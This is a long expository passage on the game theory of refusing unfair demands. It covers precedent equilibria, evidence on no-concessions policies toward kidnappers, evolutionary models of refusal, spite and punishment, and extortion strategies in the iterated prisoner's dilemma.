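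If the two players' commitments add up to more than 10, both get nothing that period. If only one commits, that player gets its demand and the other gets the rest. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division that went through.

Pei proves that when past deals set precedents for later ones, the game has equilibria in which both players commit to 5 in almost all periods, provided they are patient and the cost of committing is small. Without precedents, nobody would ever commit to less than the full 10. A player who could get 5 by staying flexible would have no reason to commit to 5, and a player who is going to pay for a commitment anyway might as well try for all 10.

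A player will accept a small loss to commit to demanding 5, even from someone who is asking for 5 anyway, because the other player might demand 10. A flexible player would then lose this period's good and also set a precedent that, in Pei's equilibria, reduces its future payoff to zero. Because both players nearly always commit to 5, a demand for 10 nearly always ends in conflict.

Suppose that a player's satisfaction is the square root of its share of the good, that the discount factor is 0.99, and that committing costs 1% of the whole good's value. Pei's formulas then imply that after an even split, each player demands 5 about 97.6% of the time, stays flexible about 2.4% of the time, and demands everything about once in 7,000 periods. The small risk that the other player will demand everything gives each player a reason to keep paying to commit.

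Some earlier models kept players moderate by having both sides waste part of the good after a greedy deal. Real players would be tempted to call off such a punishment, since it hurts them both. Pei's equilibria avoid this problem because the players waste almost nothing under any precedent, even a very unfair one. But a player who has once given up everything doesn't recover, whereas in the first example a single refusal was enough to restore fair splits. Pei shows only that these equilibria exist, so the players could settle into a worse equilibrium.

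### Governments that won't pay

Kidnapping is a harsh test of the theory, because some governments have publicly refused to make concessions for decades while others have often paid. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018), a review for the RAND Corporation, traces the American policy to March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. When a reporter asked about the group's demands, President Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the kidnappers killed both Americans and a Belgian official. Nixon's answer about this case became general policy.

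Around that time, officials mostly wanted other governments to take responsibility for protecting diplomats on their soil, and deterrence became the main justification for refusing to negotiate only later. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) used game theory to work out when a government would want to bind itself not to negotiate. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects how often kidnappings fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain.

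In the model in *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003), a pledge never to negotiate works only under strict conditions. The terrorists must believe the pledge, and neither side can be missing relevant information. The terrorists must also have nothing to gain except what they win in negotiations, and the government must spend enough on protection to stop kidnappings from succeeding. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice.

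The earlier kidnapper, who would lose 20 by harming the hostage, illustrates the condition about what terrorists gain. If ransom were all he could gain, a government that could make sure nobody paid would deter him. But if the publicity from a failed negotiation is worth 30 to him, he comes out 10 ahead even when nobody pays.

A government's pledge not to negotiate with kidnappers is hard to believe because the government doesn't know whom they will take. If the hostages matter enough, it will regret the pledge. Israel had a policy of not negotiating, but in May 1974 it was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot. Sandler and Arce suggest that a government would have to bind itself, for instance with a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in.

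### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The best evidence that a record of refusing deters later demands comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016). *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* compares three groups of countries using a changepoint model, a statistical method for detecting shifts in the underlying rate of kidnappings. Two of the groups, European Union members and countries known for paying, have several countries in common. The paper then estimates how much kidnappers' earlier successes in negotiations contributed to later kidnappings. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions in cases involving each group's citizens.

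| Hostages' nationality | Concessions, 1978–2000 | Concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries whose governments reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

For 2001–2013, Brandt and colleagues estimate that successful negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. The 87% figure is the estimated increase that the United States and Britain avoided by mostly refusing. For 1978–2013 as a whole, the estimate is 26% to 57%. Brandt and Sandler's earlier study, *Hostage taking* (2009), found that past concessions affected the number of later kidnappings more than violent endings or deaths did.

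Brazil's early diplomatic kidnappings fit this pattern. In September 1969, guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador and got 15 prisoners released in exchange. The government released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December.

But Uruguay refused to bargain, and kidnappings continued there too, often for publicity. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in both countries, and also in Argentina, where the government refused to pay but companies paid. Jenkins thinks the decline had little to do with policies on concessions. The governments had destroyed the groups responsible, often with great brutality. He concludes that the prospect of capture and punishment is the main deterrent to kidnappers. Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally did not reduce kidnappings, though arresting kidnappers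 and breaking up their organisations may work better than killing some of them.

### Why terrorists still take Americans

In the database that Jenkins uses, which covers 1970 to 2016, the two countries with the firmest policies of refusing had the most kidnapping victims. Kidnappers took 356 Americans and 149 Britons, compared with 143 French and 108 German citizens. If refusing deters kidnappers, one might expect them to avoid Americans.

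New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, which examines 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001, reports a similar order, with 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, but a large difference in what happens to them afterwards. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, compared with only 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans.

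In a 2015 study for West Point, which Jenkins summarises, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. The American refusal to pay ransoms is probably only part of the reason, since these groups were also at war with the United States and hated it intensely.

However, hostage counts are a poor measure of deterrence, because there may have been more Americans within kidnappers' reach. New America's totals include 1.57 times as many American as French hostages. If more than 1.57 times as many Americans as French people were living and travelling where kidnappers operate, an individual American was less likely to be kidnapped than a French person. Without knowing how many people of each nationality were exposed, we can't tell whether the policy worked.

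The estimates on the other side also have a weakness. An armed group that controls its own territory can win more concessions and take more hostages, so the two may rise together even if neither causes the other. Location also matters, because Al-Qaeda's kidnappers took many Europeans in former French North Africa, where there were fewer Americans and Britons to take. Brandt and colleagues' comparison over time is more informative than a simple count by nationality, but it doesn't fully solve this problem.

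The studies also measure different things. Brandt and colleagues ask whether there would have been more kidnappings if governments had conceded more often, while New America asks whether countries that refuse to pay have fewer citizens kidnapped than countries that pay. Both could be right if refusing prevents some kidnappings of Americans but other causes still make Americans the most frequent targets.

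### A record that kidnappers can't read

In Kreps and Wilson's model, every newcomer knows exactly what the chain has done before. Kidnappers know much less about a government's record, and what they know may mislead them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping that Iran would get its allies in Lebanon to free American hostages. Those allies released some hostages but kidnapped others, which kept up their supply of hostages. When the sales became public in 1986, anyone who had doubted the American pledge not to make such deals had good reason to keep doubting it.

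People may not believe that a ransom was refused, even when it was. Jenkins mentions terrorists who believed that escapes and rescues were cover stories for secret payments. In 2014, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after the government of Qatar negotiated. Everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but Qatar had reportedly arranged payments for European hostages, so many people assumed that the group had received something.

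The American policy also applies only to the American government. Other governments have released prisoners in exchange for Americans, sometimes with Washington's encouragement, and families and employers have long paid ransoms privately. A kidnapper who wants money doesn't care who pays it. The perpetrators of 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans are unknown, and Jenkins thinks most were criminal gangs after cash.

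A record of refusing won't deter groups that don't want a concession and gain from being refused. They may use hostages as shields against bombing, or make demands they know a government will reject so that they can blame it for the deaths. In Parfit's terms, these groups are giving warnings.

### Who bears the cost?

In the repeated game, the responder who loses by refusing also gets the later benefits. In hostage cases, the benefits go to other people. Suppose that 20 different responders each meet one proposer, and that a refusal by the first would bring fair offers to the other 19. The group would gain 19 × 3 = 57 units in exchange for the 2 that the first responder gives up. But the first responder would get none of the 57, so it accepts the 2. A family deciding whether to pay a ransom has the same problem, except that by refusing it would be sacrificing a relative for the sake of strangers.

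A government has more reason to refuse, since it will still be there for the next kidnapping. But a record of refusing may protect only the government. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, the guerrillas began to kidnap company executives instead, and the companies paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The refusals may well have deterred demands on the government, as the theory predicts, without making anyone else safer.

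Governments can try to solve this by banning ransom payments. Italy and Colombia both did so for a time, with little apparent effect, according to Jenkins. Families can negotiate in secret, and few people want to see a court punish parents for saving their child. In 2015 President Obama confirmed that the United States would not prosecute families who paid.

Kidnap insurers take a less drastic approach, accepting that families and companies will pay but trying to keep ransoms down. *The Price of a Life* describes how an unusually large ransom can set off more kidnappings and higher demands, which gives insurers a reason to make all their clients bargain with the same restraint. Their negotiators follow a set procedure meant to convince the kidnappers that the family has no money left, because kidnappers release a hostage only when they think they have got all they can. The family therefore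 has to keep refusing demands it could afford to meet while the hostage remains captive.

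## Can a disposition to punish unfair demands spread and last in a population?

Refusing a greedy demand may benefit only other responders, so refusers might lose out to agents that give in. Evolutionary game theory tests whether they do by modeling a population whose members use different strategies. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because their users have more offspring or because others imitate them.

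In these models, refusal can spread if proposers can often tell who will refuse, or if agents compete in very small groups. It is harder for refusal to last. Once proposers stop making greedy demands, an agent that would give in earns as much as one that would refuse, so the population can slowly lose its refusers.

### How refusers spread, and what happens next

Suppose a large population contains conceders, who accept a demand for 8, and refusers, who don't. Proposers recognise a refuser with probability r and ask it for 5. They demand 8 from everyone else, including refusers they don't recognise.

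A conceder then gets 2. A refuser gets 5 if the proposer recognises it and 0 if not, so it averages 5r. A few refusers in a population of conceders will therefore gain ground only if proposers recognise them more than 40% of the time. (The earlier figure of 62.5% applied to proposers who could also mistake a conceder for a refuser and offer it 5.)

As refusers become more common, they make up a larger share of the strangers, because proposers fail to recognise some of them. Once more than 3/8 of strangers would refuse a demand for 8, demanding 8 brings in less than 5 on average, so proposers do better to ask strangers for 5 as well. Conceders then free ride on the refusers, getting 5 without ever having refused anything.

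If proposers recognise nobody, 3/8 of the strangers is 3/8 of the population. But refusers whom proposers recognise are no longer strangers, and they don't protect conceders. If proposers recognise a fraction r of the refusers, refusers have to make up 3/(8 − 5r) of the population before the demands stop.

| Chance of recognising a refuser | Refuser's average while strangers face demands for 8 | Conceder's average | Share of refusers at which the demands stop |
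|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 37.5% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2 | 46.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 54.5% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 2 | 85.7% |

When the refusers' share is above the level in the last column, everyone earns 5 and the share changes only by chance, which biologists call drift. If it drifts below that level, proposers start demanding 8 from strangers again. Refusers then earn more than conceders and recover if the chance of recognition is 50%, but earn less and die out if it is 30%. A population that starts with plenty of refusers can therefore stay fair for a long time by luck, but refusal reliably lasts only where it could also have spread from a few individuals.

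Conceders can free ride only if proposers cannot tell them from refusers they don't recognise. If proposers also recognised conceders half the time, they would keep demanding 8 from those they recognised. Conceders would then average 3.5, compared with 5 for refusers, and refusal would not disappear through drift.

### Graded refusal in a mixed population

An agent that uses graded refusal at its lenient setting accepts a demand for 8 about 62% of the time. It gets 5 when the proposer recognises it and averages 1.24 otherwise. It does better than a conceder if proposers recognise it more than about 20% of the time, so it can spread when rare with half the recognition rate that outright refusal needs.

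Graded refusal is much worse at protecting strangers. Demanding 8 stops being worthwhile only when strangers refuse more than 37.5% of such demands, and a graded refuser refuses just 37.8% of them. So 99.2% of strangers would have to use the rule, and a single conceder among a hundred would make demanding 8 worthwhile again.

But strangers still face demands for 8, so conceders don't benefit from other players' refusals. As long as recognition stays above 20%, graded refusers earn more than conceders until almost everyone uses the graded rule. Without recognition, graded refusers average 1.24 while conceders average 2, so graded refusers die out, though more slowly than outright refusers would.

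A harsher setting, with an exponent of 2, reduces the problem. The rule then needs 29% recognition to spread and deters greedy demands once 62% of strangers use it. Some strangers who always refuse would also help. If 20% did so and another 50% used the lenient rule, proposers would meet a refusal 39% of the time, just enough to deter greedy demands.

### Faked toughness

Proposers can recognise responders who would refuse an unfair demand only by some outward sign, such as a short temper, and other responders may copy that sign. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, doubt that players can usually tell who is vengeful, partly because every responder would gain by seeming vengeful.

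Suppose some agents in the illustration are fakers, who show the sign but accept 2 when a proposer demands 8. A faker gets 5 when the proposer notices the sign, just as a refuser does, but gets 2 instead of 0 when the proposer misses it. Fakers therefore earn 2(1 − r) more than refusers on average, and they will multiply until they are more than 5/8 of those who show the sign. At that point proposers earn more by demanding 8 even from agents who show the sign, so showing it no longer brings a better offer.

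Refusers can survive this if they show the sign naturally and faking it lowers a faker's payoff enough. Fakers do worse when faking loses them more than 2(1 − r) units, where r is the recognition rate. This threshold is 1 unit with 50% recognition and 0.2 units with 90%. Gauthier's claim that people are too translucent to keep up a pretence is, in effect, a claim that this loss is large.

### Preferences that pay

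In the illustration, refusal is a fixed habit. Much of the literature is instead about which preferences would evolve. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this "indirect evolutionary approach" in 1992. Agents in such a model choose rationally given what they want, which includes things like revenge. Their material earnings then determine which preferences spread.

The survey in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) identifies two main conditions under which a preference can last even when acting on it costs money: players know one another's preferences, or players with similar preferences tend to meet. Güth and Yaari's model relies on the first condition. Proposers can see which responders are vengeful and always make them a fair offer, which corresponds to r = 1 in the illustration.

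*Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2007) models how preferences evolve among agents who play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which the responder can't refuse. Each agent must have the same preferences in both games. The agents evolve a strong desire to repay kindness and unkindness, but little interest in equality as such. This fits the evidence that people refuse an offer of 2 much more often when the proposer could have offered 5.

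It is still hard to draw conclusions about human emotions from such a result. O'Connor points out that selection acts on behaviour, so a model can show why refusal is advantageous without showing which psychological trait produces it. Anger, contempt and an urge for retribution could all make someone turn down 2 units.

### Refusal in groups of four

Huck and Oechssler show that vengeful preferences can spread even if nobody can tell who has them. In their model, proposers choose between an even split and one very unequal offer. Everyone plays everyone else in the group once in each role. Proposers know how many vengeful members the group has but not who they are.

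For example, a group of four might contain three conceders and one refuser, with every proposer demanding 8.

| | As proposer | As responder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Each conceder | 8 + 8 + 0 = 16 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 22 |

The refuser would have earned 30 by conceding, so refusing reduced its earnings by 6. But it reduced the earnings of each of the others by 8, because each of them had a demand refused, while the refuser never has to bargain with itself. Since evolution depends on relative earnings, the refuser has the advantage.

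This advantage disappears quickly as the group grows. With five members the two types tie at 32, and with six the conceders lead 42 to 40. Refusing an offer gives a relative advantage only if the offer is smaller than the total divided by the number of people in the group. In a group of 50 dividing 10 units, that means offers below 0.2. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues raise this objection to small-group explanations in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, arguing that the share worth holding out for is negligible in all but the smallest groups.

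Huck and Oechssler extend the result to a large population divided into groups that split up when they reach a maximum size. If that maximum is below the limit and mutations are rare, proposers make fair offers almost all the time in the long run. Each group needs only enough vengeful members to make the low offer unprofitable. If the maximum is above the limit, some groups may be fair while others consist entirely of agents who demand nearly everything and accept anything.

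The result depends largely on proposers being able to change their offers. In the model, they notice when vengeful members have become too few and immediately start making low offers, which gives the remaining vengeful members their advantage back. Huck and Oechssler admit that knowing the makeup of one's group is a demanding assumption. They get the opposite result when agents instead inherit fixed strategies for both roles.

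Suppose everyone offers half and refuses anything less. Agents who offer half but accept anything can drift in, because nobody makes low offers and so they earn as much as everyone else. Once there are enough of them, agents who make greedy offers and accept anything earn more than the rest and take over. To return to fair offers, the population would need two separate mutations, one that introduces refusers and another that introduces fair proposers, who benefit when refusers are present. So greedy offers prevail almost all the time.

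Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, is equally pessimistic about the ultimatum game, finding that selection eliminates every tough responder unless proposers directly observe the commitment to refuse. But in a two-stage version of the Nash demand game, toughness survives even though it can waste almost everything the players have to share.

### Insisting on half

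In a demand game, an agent can be tough simply by naming its share and sticking to it. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) compares obstinate agents, who demand a fixed share from everyone, with sophisticated agents, who recognise the other's strategy and choose the best response to it. A sophisticated agent that meets someone insisting on 8 out of 10 takes the remaining 2. Two sophisticated agents split evenly.

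If the size of the total is certain, evolution favours agents who insist on at least half, and the only stable outcome is an even split. This gives some reason to set the minimum acceptable share at 5 units out of 10, because only agents who insist on 5 lose nothing when they meet their own kind. Two agents who insist on 4 waste 2 units, and two who insist on 6 get nothing.

Sophisticated agents can coexist with agents who insist on 5, since both get 5 from everyone. But greedy agents can exploit the sophisticated ones. An agent who insists on 8 gets 8 from a sophisticated agent and nothing from one who insists on 5, so it does worse than both if more than 3/8 of the population insists on 5. An agent who demands all 10 gets even more from sophisticated agents, so more than half the population has to insist on 5 to keep that demand from spreading. The even split is safe as long as a majority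 insists on 5, but sophisticated agents are free riders, and their share of the population can drift upward and shrink that majority.

Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, tested how serious the problem is by simulating 100 agents over 50,000 rounds of bargaining. Agents occasionally copied successful strategies, and 1% of the time they switched to a random one instead. When only fixed demands were available, nearly all agents soon demanded half and kept doing so. When the sophisticated strategy was also available, the population repeatedly had periods of conflict and unequal demands.

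An earlier simulation by Jeffrey Carpenter came much closer to Ellingsen's predictions. It used 1,000 agents, had no random switching and let each strategy grow strictly in proportion to its earnings. In Dawid and Dermietzel's runs, the size of departures from an even split depended on how often agents reconsidered and how many others they could observe before copying one. So the stability of the even split depends partly on how people learn from each other, and not only on the payoffs.

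Ellingsen found that greed and conflict return when the total is uncertain. Suppose, for example, that the total is equally likely to be 10 or 6, and that only sophisticated agents can adjust to it. Two agents who insist on 5 average 2.5 each, because they get nothing when the total is 6. A sophisticated agent who meets one of them takes 5 when the total is 10 and 1 when it is 6, for an average of 3, so sophisticated agents spread.

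In a population of sophisticated agents, everyone averages 4, but someone who insists on 6 gets 6 every time. These greedy agents multiply until they make up half the population, at which point both types average 3. A quarter of all meetings are then between two greedy agents, who get nothing because their demands add up to 12. Ellingsen's earlier working paper, *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1995), makes the general point that "flexibility attracts greediness".

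### Noisy learning

In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) try to explain refusal without recognition or small groups. They argue that a responder who would refuse low offers loses very little by it if hardly anyone makes them. In their model, large populations of proposers and responders learn from experience how to divide 40 units. Some agents in each population confuse the game with another one and choose their offers or minimum acceptable shares at random.

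The outcome depends on which side makes more of these errors. Rescaled to a total of 10, the most common offers are:

| Responders' error rate | Most common offer |
|---|---|
| At least ten times the proposers' | 2.25 |
| The same as the proposers' (from 0.01% to 10%) | 1.75 |
| A tenth of the proposers' | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| A hundredth of the proposers' or less | 0.25 |

Responders slowly learn to accept low offers, but only while proposers keep making them. If such offers become rare enough, responders' random errors create new refusers as fast as existing ones learn to accept, and proposers have to offer more. Gale and his co-authors expect responders to make more of these errors than proposers do, because refusing a low offer costs the responder much less than it costs the proposer.

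Even in the most favourable case, the responder gets a little over a fifth of the total. The mechanism could explain why people refuse an offer of 1, but it doesn't lead to an even split.

### Random fluctuation

Rand and colleagues added chance to selection itself. They simulated 100 agents, each with an offer and a minimum share it would accept. Every agent played all the others as both proposer and responder. Agents tended to copy those who earned more, but the researchers could weaken this tendency until copying was almost random. Copiers also sometimes adopted a random new strategy.

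With moderately weak selection, average offers were between 30% and 50% of the total and average minimum acceptable offers were between 25% and 40%, close to what people do in experiments. If selection is weak, a strategy can spread by doing better than its rivals in direct competition even if it lowers everyone's earnings, as refusing low offers does. Frequent random changes in strategy favour generous offers, because a proposer who meets many different responders needs to offer more to avoid refusal. In an accompanying experiment, people who were less certain how well others were doing also demanded and offered more.

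Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the high offers and minimums in both models come mostly from the random new strategies. A minimum drawn at random from the whole range is 5 out of 10 on average. If selection has pushed the population's minimum down to 1, most random changes will raise it, whether or not refusal has any advantage. When Akdeniz and van Veelen allowed only small changes, up or down, average offers and minimums fell. Rand and colleagues had also tried small changes and reported results similar to their earlier ones, but Akdeniz and van Veelen found that selection then has to be much weaker to produce the minimum shares that people demand.

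Weak selection causes its own problems. As the strength of selection approaches zero, both averages approach half the total because half is the middle of the range, so one can match almost any average between 0 and 5 by choosing the right strength. In the simulations with very weak selection, nearly everyone uses the same strategy at any given moment, but that strategy changes almost at random over time. This implies more variation between populations, and less within them, than real populations show.

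Akdeniz and van Veelen's most general objection concerns the individual minimums. If refusing never benefits the refuser, selection always favours a lower minimum over a higher one. The most common minimum should then be 0, with higher ones progressively rarer. But in the experiments they pooled, more people had a minimum between 25% and 50% of the total than below 25%. They conclude that no explanation based only on error can be right, and that refusing must have brought some actual benefit. (Rand and colleagues disagree about what their own model implies. In their simulations the most common strategy had a minimum well above 0 unless selection was strong.)

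The same objection applies to the suggestion that people in experiments are selfish but make mistakes. Selfish people who sometimes erred would accept an offer of nothing half the time, since they would get nothing either way, and any positive offer more than half the time. But people refuse very low offers more often than they accept them.

Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore revised an older model by Martin Nowak and colleagues, in which proposers can sometimes find out how little a responder will accept. Responders who accept less than others then get lower offers. The model again depends on proposers recognizing which responders are tough, so it faces the same problems of faked toughness and free riding.

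### Spite

The refuser in the group of four gained by hurting others more than it hurt itself, which biologists call spite. Patrick Forber and Rory Smead studied a more general route to the same result, in which agents meet their own kind less often than they would by chance. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) describes the finding as fairness that evolves through the emergence of spite.

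Suppose two types of player both demand 8 as proposers. The selfish type accepts such demands and the spiteful type refuses them. Each pair plays twice, switching roles the second time.

| | Against a selfish agent | Against a spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent's total** | 10 | 2 |
| **Spiteful agent's total** | 8 | 0 |

If selfish and spiteful agents meet at random, the selfish type always earns 2 more. But if the two types are equally common and more than 62.5% of meetings are between opposite types, the spiteful agents earn more. Once refusals are frequent, a proposer who asks for 5 earns more than one who asks for 8, so fair offers can spread.

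A few spiteful agents could not start this process in a large population. Even if they never met one another, most selfish agents would still meet other selfish agents and earn 10. The spiteful type would have to reach a fifth of the population to break even. Small groups are different because a lone refuser can't meet itself and is already a noticeable share of the group.

Patra and colleagues found that prejudice can make spite common even if agents meet at random. Their agents offer either 1 or 5 out of 10 and set a minimum they will accept, also either 1 or 5. The spiteful strategy is to offer 1 and accept no less than 5. Some agents are prejudiced and raise their low offers and lower their high minimums only when they meet another prejudiced agent.

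When this favouritism is worth less than 2 units, prejudiced spiteful agents still refuse one another's offers. At 2 units, they offer each other 3 and accept 3. They then avoid the losses from fighting their own kind but still refuse low offers from outsiders, and in the simulations the share of spiteful agents jumps at this point. Refusal spreads in this model by helping one group do better than another. It gives outsiders a reason to offer more, but the prejudiced agents have no similar reason to treat outsiders fairly.

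### Longer relationships

Repeated encounters might help refusers, since a proposer can learn from a refusal. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) tested this with separate populations of proposers and responders who bargain in pairs over an uncertain number of rounds. Both sides choose simultaneously between a high share and a low one, and can respond only to what the other did in the previous round.

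The most robust fair combination was a complying proposer, who starts with an even split and then offers whatever the responder last asked for, and a responder who always insists on half. It resisted rivals who always made and accepted low offers, no matter how long the relationship was likely to last.

Responders who comply do worse in long relationships. They ask for half in the first round and then for whatever the proposer last offered. A proposer who always demands 8 is refused once and gets 8 in every later round. If the chance of another round is δ, this greedy proposer averages 8δ per round and a fair one averages 5, so the greedy proposer does better when δ is above 5/8. In Mandal and colleagues' simulations, which used a lower unfair offer, the critical value was about 0.53. Fair splits were less common above that value, so longer relationships led to less fairness.

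This is consistent with the earlier finding that a patient agent should refuse in order to protect its record. A complying responder refuses once and then gives in, which teaches the proposer that greedy demands will soon be accepted. But free riding returns here too, because complying responders earn exactly as much against complying proposers as responders who always insist on half, so they can drift into the population. The fair combination was not stable against rivals that paired these complying responders with greedy proposers.

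### Punishment can protect unfair norms too

Many of these models allow only one fair offer and one unfair one, so agents can refuse only offers below half. The models show how refusal might maintain an even split once half is the minimum acceptable offer, but they can't explain why the minimum would be half. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group, if people also punish those who fail to punish.

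Suppose that custom entitles proposers to 8 of 10 units, and that onlookers enforce it by paying 1 unit to take 3 from anyone who breaks it. A responder who refuses the remaining 2 ends up with −3, so accepting is better. An onlooker who doesn't punish a refusal also breaks the custom and would lose 3, so paying 1 is better. If everyone follows the custom, nobody has to pay anything. The same punishments would sustain a custom that gives proposers 5, 9 or nothing.

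Second-order punishment of this kind also solves the free-rider problem among punishers, but only once the custom is established. A few people who tried to enforce a new custom in a large population would lose a lot by it, because they would have to punish nearly everyone. Whichever custom becomes common first therefore has a great advantage, even if it is unfair. The experiments in Athens and Muscat show that people do sometimes punish others for contributing generously.

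Competition between groups doesn't favour fairer customs in the ultimatum game. Rand and colleagues note that a group whose members make and accept minimal offers earns the same on average as a fair group, since every deal shares out the whole amount. Groups lose only when their members refuse offers, so competition between groups would favour accepting any division over holding out for a better one.

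Ellingsen's argument for an equal split also depends on agents bargaining with others from the same population. Insisting on 5 wins there because it is the only demand that adds up to exactly 10 when both sides make it. If landlords bargain only with tenants, a custom in which every landlord insists on 8 and every tenant settles for 2 works just as well, because those demands also add up to 10.

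## What becomes of extortion in repeated games?

Repeating a game can help greedy players as well as those who refuse them. A player can keep most of the gains by following a fixed rule under which the other player earns the most by giving in. These extortion strategies work well against opponents that only try to raise their own scores. But they do badly against each other, and people often resist them even when this lowers their own scores.

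The usual setting is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each. Over many rounds, a player can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by rewarding it. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move.

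A player that always defects gets at least 1 per round. The players are therefore dividing only the surplus above 1, and ending up with 1 each is like getting nothing in the ultimatum game.

### Fixing the ratio

Theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair division of this surplus. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. Their extortioner looks only at the previous round, yet over a long game it guarantees that

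extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (other player's average − 1)

whatever the other player does. The extortioner chooses χ, the extortion factor. A factor of 4 divides the surplus in the same ratio as a demand for 8 out of 10 units. With a factor of 3, one version of the rule looks like this:

| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × the other's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
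|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The last column is 1/26 of the middle column, plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated. Each round therefore raises or lowers the extortioner's chance of cooperating in proportion to how far it is ahead of or behind its 3-to-1 target. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game these changes must almost cancel out. The middle column therefore averages zero, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the other player's.

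The other player can't escape by remembering more of the game or by changing its strategy quickly. It can only choose how large the surplus will be. If it cooperates at random in a given share of rounds, the averages are:

| Other player cooperates | Its average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% of the time | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% of the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% of the time | 1.73 | 3.20 |
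| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Suppose this player adapts by trying small changes and keeping those that raise its score. Every increase in cooperation earns it a little more, so it ends up always cooperating and getting 1.91, well below the 3 it would get if both cooperated. Press and Dyson ran simulations with a factor of 5, and in all of them the adapting player ended up with 1.59 and the extortioner with 3.94. They didn't prove that every path of small improvements leads to this outcome.

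A player that thinks the extortioner might change its rule can instead stop cooperating, which hurts both sides, in the hope that the extortioner will lower its extortion factor. Press and Dyson point out that the game is then an ultimatum game. But if the extortioner has set its strategy and "gone to lunch", holding out achieves nothing, just as refusing achieves nothing against a proposer who would have made the same demand whatever the answer.

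### When extortioners meet

Two extortioners with a factor of 3 can't each have three times the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero. So they get 1 each, the same as two players who always defect.

This limits how far extortion can spread. Among players who always cooperate, extortioners with a factor of 3 spread only until they make up 4/9 of the population. Everyone then averages about 2.5, while a player who always defects would average 3.2.

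Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations whose members copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. An unconditional cooperator among defectors gets nothing and soon disappears. An extortioner does as well as the defectors, so extortioners can drift in, and once they are common, cooperating pays better than defecting. (Tit-for-tat can open the way for cooperation in the same manner.)

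In large populations the eventual winner was usually win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. Extortioners persisted in very small populations, where beating one's opponent matters more than earning a lot. Refusers had the same advantage in the group of four described earlier. With the payoffs in these simulations, the advantage disappeared in populations of more than about ten.

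Extortioners do better if they belong to a separate population and never meet each other, as when a host species interacts with the organisms living inside it. But once the other side always cooperates, defecting every time yields more than extorting, and if the extortioners switch to defecting, the other side has no reason to keep cooperating. Extortion therefore lasts only if the extorting population evolves too slowly to make that switch, which works like a commitment to keep extorting. When Hilbe and his co-authors let the organisms inside the host evolve much faster than the host, the host ended up with more than 90% of the surplus on average. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other.

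Extortioners could also try to recognise and cooperate with one another. Adami and Hintze considered this in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012), but concluded that the advantage would be short-lived because rival strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition. Faked toughness among refusers is a similar problem.

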